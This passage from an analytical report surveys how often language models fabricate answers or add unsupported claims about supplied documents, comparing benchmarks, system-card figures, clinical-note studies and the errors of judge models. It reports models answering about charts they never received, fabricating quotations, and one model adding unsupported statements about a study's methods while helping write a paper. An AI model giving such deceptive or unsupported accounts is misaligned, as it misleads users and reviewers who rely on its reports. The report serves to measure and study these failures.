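The models' confidence scores were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Each reply had to include a score from 0 to 100, and with the full folder, 72% of the wrong answers that had a score were rated 80 or higher. GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers from the relevant files at 90 or higher, so a cutoff of 90 would not have removed any of the 21 that were wrong.

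Several conclusions depend on the grading program, which accepts a reply if it contains the expected answer or a listed variant. It rejected some correct replies because they used another form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When Sánchez added a strict set of equivalents, 46 replies changed from wrong to right, about a sixth of those the program had marked wrong. Sánchez treats this as a sign of where the grader fails and leaves the published scores unchanged. Under a fuller provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with high confidence falls from 72% to about 50%.

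The regrading matters even more to anyone hoping one vendor's model will catch another's errors. Of the questions that any of the six models failed, at least four models failed together on 47% under the original grading and 14% under the regrading. Failures overlap under both gradings, but the data can't show by how much.

Forty-one questions are also too few to rank the models. Sánchez found two of the questions faulty, and without them, the drop in accuracy from the relevant files to the full folder is clearly larger than chance only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (17.9 points, 95% interval 7.7 to 29.1) and Qwen3.8-Max (13.7 points, 1.7 to 25.6). To pass a third question, an answer had to include a detail that the question didn't ask for. Models from three companies happened to include it and sometimes passed, while models from the other three always failed.

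Sánchez also describes a fabrication that the 41 questions would not have caught. While helping to write the paper, Claude Fable 5 copied tables correctly from the results files but made three unsupported statements about how the study worked, including one about the purpose of a program in the project folder. Its tone was the same throughout, and Sánchez noticed the fabrication only because the account was inconsistent. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a reply with accurate numbers can still contain unsupported statements.

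### Images and pages that never arrived

Sometimes the document is missing because an upload failed or a web page did not load. Abstaining should be easiest in this case, since there is no near-miss passage to mistake for an answer. OpenAI tested this with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, after removing all the charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the earlier model o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, in effect answering about a chart it had never received. GPT-5's reasoning version did so 9% of the time.

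OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this kind of situation by removing important content from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The 9% therefore shows that training can greatly reduce the error in situations like those the model was trained on, but it is weaker evidence about other situations. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable and underspecified questions, GPT-5 abstained in only 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

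The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports much higher rates for the missing charts. The table also includes a test in which the web browsing tool returned errors, so the model never received the page it needed. All figures are percentages for the models' reasoning versions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
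| Missing chart, unspecified format | 87 | 9 | – | – |
| Missing chart, lenient format | – | – | 34.1 | 54.0 |
| Missing chart, strict format | – | – | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Browsing tool returns errors | 61 | 11 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such an instruction to the letter cannot report that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction. This explains why its rate was so much higher with the strict format, but not why the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54.0% with the lenient one.

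The format problem can easily arise in ordinary software. A company that extracts invoice totals into a database may require a number in every field, and a model that follows that rule will produce a number even for an invoice that failed to upload. RIKER and the radiology test both gave the model an explicit way to decline, so their rates probably understate how often models fabricate answers when a form does not allow "unknown".

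These rates are also a poor guide to how often the problem arises in everyday use. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's monitors flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive in some way, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.2 was therefore more honest overall, even though it was worse at detecting a missing chart, presumably because missing charts are rare in those conversations.

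Later cards use other tests. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) give no missing-chart rate and report deception on prompts that resemble normal use. For factual errors, the GPT-5.5 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. This measures whether claims are true, so it can't show whether a supplied document supports them.

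The Astra card does include a task that needs a search tool the model doesn't have. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is good evidence that Astra is more likely than Sol to disclose that a source is missing. The task doesn't test how Astra handles a document that lacks the answer, which was the harder problem for GPT-5 as well.

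### Which comparisons hold

The radiology study tested commercial and open-weight models on the same questions. The three highest false-answer rates that stand out from chance all came from open-weight models, but GPT-OSS 120B, which is also open-weight, was level with the Anthropic and Google models at 13.0%. Commercial models therefore do not necessarily have lower false-answer rates. The study also includes questions that nobody designed as traps, and even strong models gave false answers to these far more often than the best models do on RIKER.

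These results do not show that real documents raise a model's false-answer rate from 1% to 12%, because the lowest RIKER rates belong to models that Sinha and McDonald did not test, and the two tests differ in subject, question style and how reliable their labels are. For example, a RIKER trap question about a lease between two parties who appear nowhere in the documents clearly has no answer there, but it may be harder to tell whether a document answers a question about gallbladder stones.

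The measures themselves also differ:

| Test | What counts as an error | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| RIKER | A specific answer to a trap question | Trap questions |
| Radiology reports | An answer to a question the report does not answer | Unanswerable questions |
| Data room | A freely given wrong answer | All replies, to questions with answers |
| Missing charts | An answer about a chart the model never received | Questions with the chart removed |

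Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 15.6% on the radiology test and 14.8% in the data room with the relevant files. These figures are close but not comparable, because the first counts answers where the model should have declined and the second counts mistakes where it should have answered. GPT-5.6 Sol's 10.3% on RIKER and 17.1% in the data room are not comparable either.

Two results on the same dataset can also differ because of the prompt. Llama 4 Scout's false-answer rate on the radiology questions ranged from 12% to 40% depending on which worked examples the prompt contained. OpenAI's missing-chart figures were not all measured the same way. The GPT-5 card counts responses that a classifier judged deceptive, while the GPT-5.2 card describes measuring whether the model attempted an answer, so the apparent rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 may partly reflect the change of method. The rise from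 GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is a more reliable comparison because both figures come from the same card.

Neither the radiology study nor the data-room audit tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The most closely related models in the document tests described so far are Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on RIKER, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the radiology reports. Their rates are poor predictors of their successors' rates, since GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing charts more often than the model it replaced.

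## How often do models add claims the document does not support?

Even when a document answers the question, a model may add statements that the document does not support. Published rates for these unsupported claims vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches a result in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), for which doctors checked AI-written notes of medical consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, but those errors could have affected as many as 42% of the notes.

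In most tests, researchers give a model a document, ask for a summary or a long answer, and then check the reply against the document. The checker may be a person, a judge model or a detector.

### Rates per sentence and per reply

Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of containing an unsupported claim, independently of the other sentences. Then a reply of *n* sentences has no unsupported claims with probability 0.99ⁿ, and at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

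| Sentences in the reply | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one unsupported claim (%) | 4.9 | 9.6 | 18.2 | 39.5 |

The model is equally reliable in every column, so a rate per reply makes models that write more look worse. But a model can lower its rate per sentence by padding its reply. If 2 of 10 sentences are unsupported, adding ten supported ones cuts the rate from 20% to 10%.

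The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) checked 40 replies to a journalist's questions about a collection of documents. Its averages imply 36 hallucinations in total. If these had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 24 replies, but they all fell in 12. A per-reply rate calculated from a per-sentence rate is therefore likely to be too high, and working out by how much requires the original data.

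Summarizing and answering questions are also different tasks, even when both rates count whole replies. A model writing a summary can choose which facts to include and leave out anything unclear, while a model answering a question has to address that question even if the document contains little about it.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, publishes one of the best-known sets of rates. It gives every model the same articles and asks for a "concise and factual summary". The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under 20% of the original length. If the text is missing or unreadable, the model can decline with a set sentence.

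Vectara then runs its own detector, HHEM, which gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated, and the published rate is their share of the total. A summary with one invented detail therefore counts the same as one with five. A higher threshold would raise the rate for every model.

Refusals do not count towards the hallucination rate, so a model could rank higher by refusing to summarise the hardest articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and it kept models that summarised less than 95% out of its top 25.

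The original test in Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had models summarize 1,000 articles, and the best models eventually made almost no errors. In an August 2025 copy of the leaderboard, the lowest hallucination rate was 0.6%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.7% and OpenAI's o3-mini-high had 0.8%. The order of these models meant little, because a gap of 0.2 points is only about two summaries in a thousand.

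In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with a set of more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex, such as a chip's reference manual that explains which pins select which start-up mode. The lowest rate at launch was 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

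The lowest rate on the new test was more than five times the old test's low of 0.6%, which was measured on easy articles. Vectara also changed the prompt slightly, but the change in articles probably accounts for most of the increase, because rates on the new test rose with both article length and complexity.

With this many articles, chance shifts each rate by less than one percentage point, so it cannot explain the gap between 3.3% and 13.6%. The detector's mistakes could matter more. Vectara keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training their models on the test but also makes it hard for outsiders to check the detector's results.

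Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and it promotes both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. High hallucination rates make such products look more necessary, although this interest gives the company no obvious reason to favour one developer's models over another's.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding test covers a wider range of long replies. Cheng and colleagues describe its second version, which keeps the requests from the first and changes the judge models and their instructions. Human contractors wrote the requests, which include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. In one, the user provides a study of pregnancy after the age of 40 and asks for its results on three kinds of complications. The contractors avoided tasks that require expert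 knowledge, mathematics or interpreting the author's intent, so those demands should not be a major cause of failure.

The judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A reply counts as accurate only if it is both fully supported and adequate, and the score is the average of the two judges' results.

Cheng and colleagues use two judge models from different companies because models tend to favour their own output. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, because both judges were also among the 15 models tested, and they ranked second and third. The table shows the December 2025 scores for ten of the models, each with a margin of error of about two to three points.

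| Model | Adequate and fully supported replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 |

The best model failed on 25.8% of requests, but fabrication is only one possible cause. A reply can also fail because it is too vague, because it misreports something the document does contain, or because a judge made a mistake. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, but the scores alone don't show whether it fabricated more or gave less complete answers.

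The choice of test also affects which models look best. Gemini 3 Pro came fourth on FACTS but missed the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard. The tests differ in their tasks, checkers and adequacy requirements, and any of these might explain the gap. Document length and the unit of counting don't explain it, because both tests use documents of up to 32,000 tokens and can fail a whole reply for one bad claim. Vectara's ranking is more useful to a buyer who wants short summaries, while FACTS is closer to the work of an assistant that writes full answers.

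### Clinical notes checked by doctors

Human reviewers avoid some of the uncertainty about automatic checkers. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers also looked for relevant information in the transcript that was missing from the note.

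Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 contained a hallucination. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if the errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination and 17% at least one major one. Both figures would be lower if the errors were concentrated in fewer notes.

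The researchers also counted more than pure invention as hallucination. They classed 43% of the hallucinations as fabricated and another 30% as negations, in which the note contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Many negations are closer to misreadings, but they can be just as dangerous. If a patient mentions an allergy and the note records that they have none, a doctor could prescribe the wrong drug.

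The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, so it does not describe any single system that a clinic could buy. Some experiments had much worse results than others. In one, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes it produced this way contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total for all 450 notes. An experiment with a more direct prompt produced nine, and one of the best produced three. The numbered experiments also include one in which doctors wrote the notes and another in which the model revised a deliberately poor note.

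Asgari and colleagues report that better instructions cut major hallucinations by 75%, but this was a drop from 4 to 1, in 25 notes each, which could easily be chance. The increase from 9 to 54 is much too large to be chance. The study is therefore better evidence that a bad procedure can cause fabrication than that their best prompt prevents it.

Omissions were more common than hallucinations. GPT-4 left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%, and the doctors classed 286 of these as major. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely to be major, at 44% compared with 17% of omissions. But the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a clinic that checked only for invented content would miss most of the serious errors.

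The results do not suggest that a model has to write very little to avoid hallucinations. In one series of four experiments, changes to the prompt reduced major omissions from 61 to none, while total hallucinations went from four to three.

Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. GPT-4 averaged 0.42 hallucinations per note. The comparison is encouraging for AI notes, but the two studies used different reviewers and may not have counted the same things as errors.

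The sample is also narrower than the figure of 450 notes suggests. The number of transcript sentences is exactly 18 times 2,755, which implies that every experiment used the same 25 consultations. These came from a dataset of mock consultations. GPT-4 is also now an old model. The researchers work at Tortus AI, which makes software for clinical notes, and took their starting prompts from its product.

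*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) collected 147 written comments from 10 physicians who used AI summaries inside a working hospital records system. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, which is consistent with the larger number of omissions in the GPT-4 notes. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record called it "moderate", an error that could lead to the wrong treatment. The comments can't be used to calculate an error rate because the physicians reported only the errors they noticed.

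Another team reviewed summaries that GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 wrote of 100 emergency department visits. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports both hallucinations and omissions, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that Asgari's reviewers classed 44% of hallucinations as major, because they considered what could happen if an error went uncorrected. Many errors that could affect treatment may be unlikely to injure anyone.

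### Questions from a newsroom

Hagar and colleagues studied a task in which reporting is harder to separate from interpretation. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. In July and August 2025 they put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. The broadest question asked for the main arguments for a ban, and the most specific asked for testimony in a court case, with page numbers. They asked the questions with sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, but could not test ChatGPT on the largest set because of its upload limit.

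One researcher then checked every sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of the 40 replies. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT (4 of 10) and Gemini (6 of 15), and 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15). The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the number of questions each tool received shows which counts belong to it.

The sample is too small to support Hagar and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. If all three tools were equally reliable, a gap this large between NotebookLM and the other two would still arise about 15% of the time. Hagar and colleagues also credit NotebookLM's citations for its better results, but the tools use different models and handle documents differently, so even a clear difference would not show that citations caused it.

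The descriptions of the errors are more useful than the rates. The tools often made unsupported claims about the documents themselves, such as saying that an article was "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated this. They also dropped attributions. A senator's opinion at a hearing, for example, became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Invented names and numbers were a minority of the errors.

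A reply that states the senator's opinion without attribution makes an unsupported claim, because the document shows only that the senator holds that opinion. This error is easy to overlook, since someone who searches the source will find the senator's words and may conclude that the reply is accurate. A reviewer who looked only for invented facts would have recorded a much lower rate from the same 40 replies.

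Several of the more serious errors involved made-up quotations. ChatGPT also described the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that was not in the document it cited. The researchers' conclusion that models "don't invent facts" is therefore stronger than their own data support.

### Do reasoning models add more?

Many of the models that did badly on Vectara's new test are reasoning models. An earlier comparison had already raised the suspicion that reasoning increases fabrication. Xu and Mendelevitch reported in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* that DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated at a rate of 14.3% on the old articles, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so the two models are similar in many ways apart from R1's ability to reason.

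Xu and Mendelevitch analysed the results for Vectara and did not think reasoning was the main cause. They found that R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding true facts missing from the article. These additions resemble the correct "2016" in the summary of the London mayoral election.

In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, Mendelevitch blamed R1's high hallucination rate on its additional training, which may have taught the model to reason at the expense of other abilities. The same comparison supports this explanation, because reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had the lowest rates, which would be unlikely if reasoning itself caused the problem.

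Reasoning models also did better under a different checker. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, a judge model that Vectara's researchers supply with human-marked examples of hallucinations. It scores summaries, answers and short texts written from data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists results for 12 models, and the three lowest hallucination rates are all from reasoning models: 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for an updated R1. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, had 11.9%. But o3-mini-high, a reasoning model, had 12.5%, despite its 0.8% on Vectara's old articles.

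The FACTS scores are just as mixed. Of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest and o4-mini lowest, and both are reasoning models. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 scored higher than o3 and o4-mini but well below GPT-5. Scores evidently differ much more between reasoning models than they do because of any general effect of reasoning.

Longer summaries could explain part of the pattern on Vectara's leaderboard, since each extra sentence is another chance to add an unsupported claim. But for length to explain the whole gap between Gemini 3 Pro (13.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3.3%), Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need to be about 4.4 times as long, assuming that both models had the same error rate per sentence and that errors were independent. That seems unlikely, since both models are told to be concise.

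The harder articles cannot explain the gap by themselves either, because every model summarised the same ones. They would have to cause more trouble for reasoning models than for other models. Reasoning models may be more inclined to draw their own conclusions from a text, which Vectara's prompt forbids even when the conclusions are correct. This would rarely have mattered with short news articles, but a long technical manual gives a model more opportunities to do it. The launch results are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show whether it is correct.

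On balance, some reasoning models do add more unsupported claims, and their training is a more likely cause than reasoning itself. A cleaner test would switch reasoning on and off in the same model and compare summaries of equal length. Lewis compared models with reasoning on and off on RIKER's trap questions. Reasoning nearly eliminated false answers from one model and doubled them in another.

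## How much of the measured rate is error in the test?

In some tests, error may account for most of the measured rate. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 5,010 questions labelled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0. Claude answered 8.50% of them and Gemini 11.26%. A judge model compared those answers with the source paragraphs and found over 90% of them supported. If the judge is right, both models' false-answer rates are about 1%.

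Tests for unsupported claims have a similar problem, because both the detectors and the people used to check statements against a document make mistakes.

### Rejudging false answers on SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0 counts any answer to a question labelled unanswerable as wrong, so a correct answer to a mislabelled question is counted as an error. To look for such cases, Sekharan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each of these answers with its question and paragraph, but not the label. The model first had to decide whether the paragraph answered the question, then score the answer from 0 to 1 for support and completeness. A score of 0.95 or more counted as acceptance.

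| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions labelled unanswerable | 426 (8.50%) | 564 (11.26%) |
| Answers the judge accepted | 385 | 517 |
| Answers left over | 41 (0.82%) | 47 (0.94%) |

If the accepted answers are right, the questions they respond to are answerable and should not count in the denominator either. The rates then become 41 of 4,625 (0.9%) for Claude and 47 of 4,493 (1.0%) for Gemini.

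The new scores would also remove Claude's apparent advantage. The judge accepted 517 of Gemini's answers, but Claude answered only 426 questions, so it must have declined at least 91 that Gemini answered acceptably. Those refusals would be unnecessary, but Claude's over-abstention rate doesn't include them because the benchmark scored them as correct.

### Are the labels wrong, or the judge?

When Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD 2.0, they inspected 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable in the same public portion of the dataset and found that 7 had answers. At that rate, about 350 of the 5,010 labels would be wrong. If both models answered all 350 correctly, Claude's false-answer rate would fall to 1.6% and Gemini's to 4.6%.

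However, 7 in 100 is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%. Wrong labels would explain only a third of Claude's false answers and a quarter of Gemini's at the low end of that interval, but could explain all of them at the high end. The human check is therefore compatible with the judge's verdict but can't confirm it.

The judge could also be too lenient. It accepted about 95% of the models' differently worded answers to answerable questions. The rate could be that high because the two models are strong and usually right, or because the judge rarely rejects an answer. Sekharan and colleagues did not have anyone review the disputed answers, and they warn that the judge's acceptance of an answer doesn't prove the label wrong.

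A lenient judge could easily make the same mistakes as the models on trap questions. In one SQuAD 2.0 paragraph, Union forces leave Jacksonville, fight the Battle of Olustee, and then return to hold the city for the rest of the war. The trap question is after which battle they left for good. "The Battle of Olustee" looks supported unless the judge notices that Union forces never left for good.

For the original 8.5% to be right, though, the judge would have to be very lenient. If it wrongly accepted half of all false answers, Claude's 41 rejected answers would imply about 82 false ones, or 1.6%. For all 426 to be false, it would have to have accepted 90% of them. GPT judges did about that badly in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), missing 90.7% of the hallucinations in replies from a mental-health chatbot. If all 426 of Claude's answers were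 false, a judge with that miss rate would have rejected about 40 of them, close to the actual 41.

GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error in another test. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), it missed only 2% of replies with fabrications but wrongly flagged 70% of clean ones. That test used a different interface, longer replies and different instructions, so it is weak evidence about the model's behaviour on SQuAD.

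Wrong labels probably explain most of the false answers, since the human check found roughly enough wrong labels to account for them, and a short answer is fairly easy to check against one paragraph. True rates between 1% and 5% look more plausible than 8.5% or 11.3%. One person could settle this by reviewing the 990 disputed answers, which would take about 17 hours at one minute each, the time Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested to workers answering the questions.

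Label error also depends on how the questions were written. *AGent* (2023) describes a program that automatically creates unanswerable questions. A manual check of 100 questions from each of two sets found only one answerable question in one set and two in the other.

### How well do detectors agree with people?

Judges do well on short factual answers. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), a GPT-5-mini judge agreed with the majority vote of five doctoral students on 99 of 100 answers to trivia questions asked without documents. Summaries are harder to judge because each contains many claims, and one wrong word can make a claim unsupported.

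A detector's sensitivity is the share of fabricated replies it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean replies it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and random guessing scores 50%.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested hallucination detectors on deliberately difficult summaries in *FaithBench*. They chose 75 passages from Vectara's old leaderboard because five popular detectors often disagreed about the summaries, and took ten models' summaries of each passage. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in the field, marked the unsupported parts. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 56.2% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt and 55.3% for Vectara's HHEM-2.1. Detectors would do better on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues left out the cases that were easy to classify.

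The annotators didn't always agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.75 for clear cases, but only 0.58 when they also had to label borderline ones. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

Some of the disagreement is about what should count, because some additions are true but missing from the source, like the correct "2016" in the summary of the London mayoral election. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made many of these. It tied for third among the ten models, with a rate of 48%, when only clearly unwanted fabrications counted, but came seventh, with a rate of 83%, when all unsupported additions counted.

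A judge does much better when it has human examples. Vectara's FaithJudge checks each summary using human annotations of the other nine summaries of the same passage. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that, with borderline cases excluded, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted fabrications (81% sensitivity) and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones (87% specificity). It flagged about half of the 151 borderline summaries.

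FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking than that of Vectara's HHEM leaderboard. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the annotators, while the leaderboard reversed 16. But FaithJudge requires people to first annotate other summaries of every passage in the test.

### Newer judges make different errors

Two judges can have the same balanced accuracy and report very different hallucination rates. Liu and colleagues tested six judges on 2,675 replies from RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and other texts written from documents. People had marked any unsupported content in the replies. Most of the judges were decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The table shows four of the six. The last column uses each judge's error rates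 to calculate the hallucination rate it would report if the true rate were 5%.

| Judge | Fabricated replies missed (%) | Clean replies flagged (%) | Rate reported if the true rate is 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5 | 3.2 | 6 |
| jev | 20.6 | 14.4 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9 | 28.8 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 70 | 71 |

The first three judges all have a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%. Someone who chose among them by that number could report a rate of 6% or 32% for the same replies. GPT-6 Sol would suit a hospital that wants to catch nearly every fabrication and has staff to review the false alarms, but its raw count would greatly overstate how often a good model fabricates.

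Some judges agree well with people. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators checked a judge's verdicts on 150 examples. The judge's agreement with them was 0.80 and 0.86 on a scale that corrects for chance, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.79.

The FaithJudge paper also used several models as judges to test whether each favoured its own replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, behind o3-mini-high, while o3-mini-high and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini first. So self-preference had little effect on the top places in this comparison, although other judges could behave differently.

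### Correcting a measured rate

If testers know a detector's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct for its errors. The detector flags two kinds of reply: fabricated ones that it catches, and clean ones that it flags by mistake. In symbols,

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

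Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.93, so it wrongly flags 7% of clean replies. The true rate is (0.10 − 0.07) ÷ (0.80 − 0.07), or 4.1%. In 1,000 replies, 41 would contain a fabrication, and the detector would catch 33 of them. It would also flag 67 of the 959 clean replies, so two-thirds of its 100 flags would be false alarms.

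If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the estimated true rate is 0 ÷ 0.70, or zero, because the detector would flag 100 of 1,000 clean replies. Lowering the specificity by three points therefore changes the estimate from one fabricated reply in 25 to none.

People would have to identify about 1,100 clean replies, and check the detector's verdict on each, to estimate a specificity of 0.93 to within 1.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. FaithJudge's specificity of 87% is based on 203 clean summaries, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 91%.

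The correction can also fail when the detector's error rates come from a different set of replies. FaithJudge's lowest published hallucination rate is 6.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correcting it with FaithJudge's sensitivity and specificity on FaithBench gives about −10%, which is impossible. FaithJudge must therefore raise fewer false alarms on Gemini's replies than on the difficult FaithBench summaries. If it still catches 81% of fabrications, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from zero, if every flag is a false alarm, to 7.7%, if none are.

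Comparisons between models have the same weakness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied judges that marked answers to exam questions. For one judge on biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5. The correction for judge error divides by this number, so errors in estimating it matter more when it is small. Fiedler shows that applying one model's correction to both can make the worse model appear better, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value.

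### Fabrications that detectors and people miss

The true rate can also be higher than the measured one. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 has no false alarms and flags 10% of replies, the true rate is 12.5%. Whether a detector overstates or understates the true rate depends on that rate as well as on the detector's errors. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.93 overstates true rates below 26% and understates higher ones. A detector with very few false alarms begins to understate the true rate at a much lower level.

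Perplexity Decider misses more replies when the fabrications are few or subtle. In the RAGTruth test, it caught 96% of replies with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. Its sensitivity fell from 71% to 42% when the annotators had marked all the errors as subtle. If it flagged 10% of a model's replies and all the fabrications were subtle, the true fabrication rate would be about 17.5%. Better models probably make fewer and subtler errors, so their measured rates may fall faster than their true rates.

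Bao and colleagues analysed 13 detectors on FaithBench, and for nine of them, over 70% of the errors were unwanted fabrications that the detector had failed to flag.

People miss fabrications too, which makes it harder to measure a detector's accuracy. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked at four collections of summaries in which annotators had given each summary a single label. Five judge models then checked the summaries sentence by sentence. All five flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that annotators had labeled faithful, depending on the collection. A human reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

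Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators often judge a summary by its overall impression, so they miss one bad sentence among several good ones. A detector that makes the same mistake will then agree with the labels more often than one that catches the bad sentence. Ranking detectors by their agreement with annotators can therefore favor lenient ones.

People still make mistakes when they check each sentence separately. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators labelled individual sentences against long documents. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was correct about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were correct 89% of the time. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that 6.7% of 1,749 fact-checking examples had wrong labels and another 9.1% were ambiguous. Correcting the errors and removing the ambiguous cases changed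 the ranking of the models.

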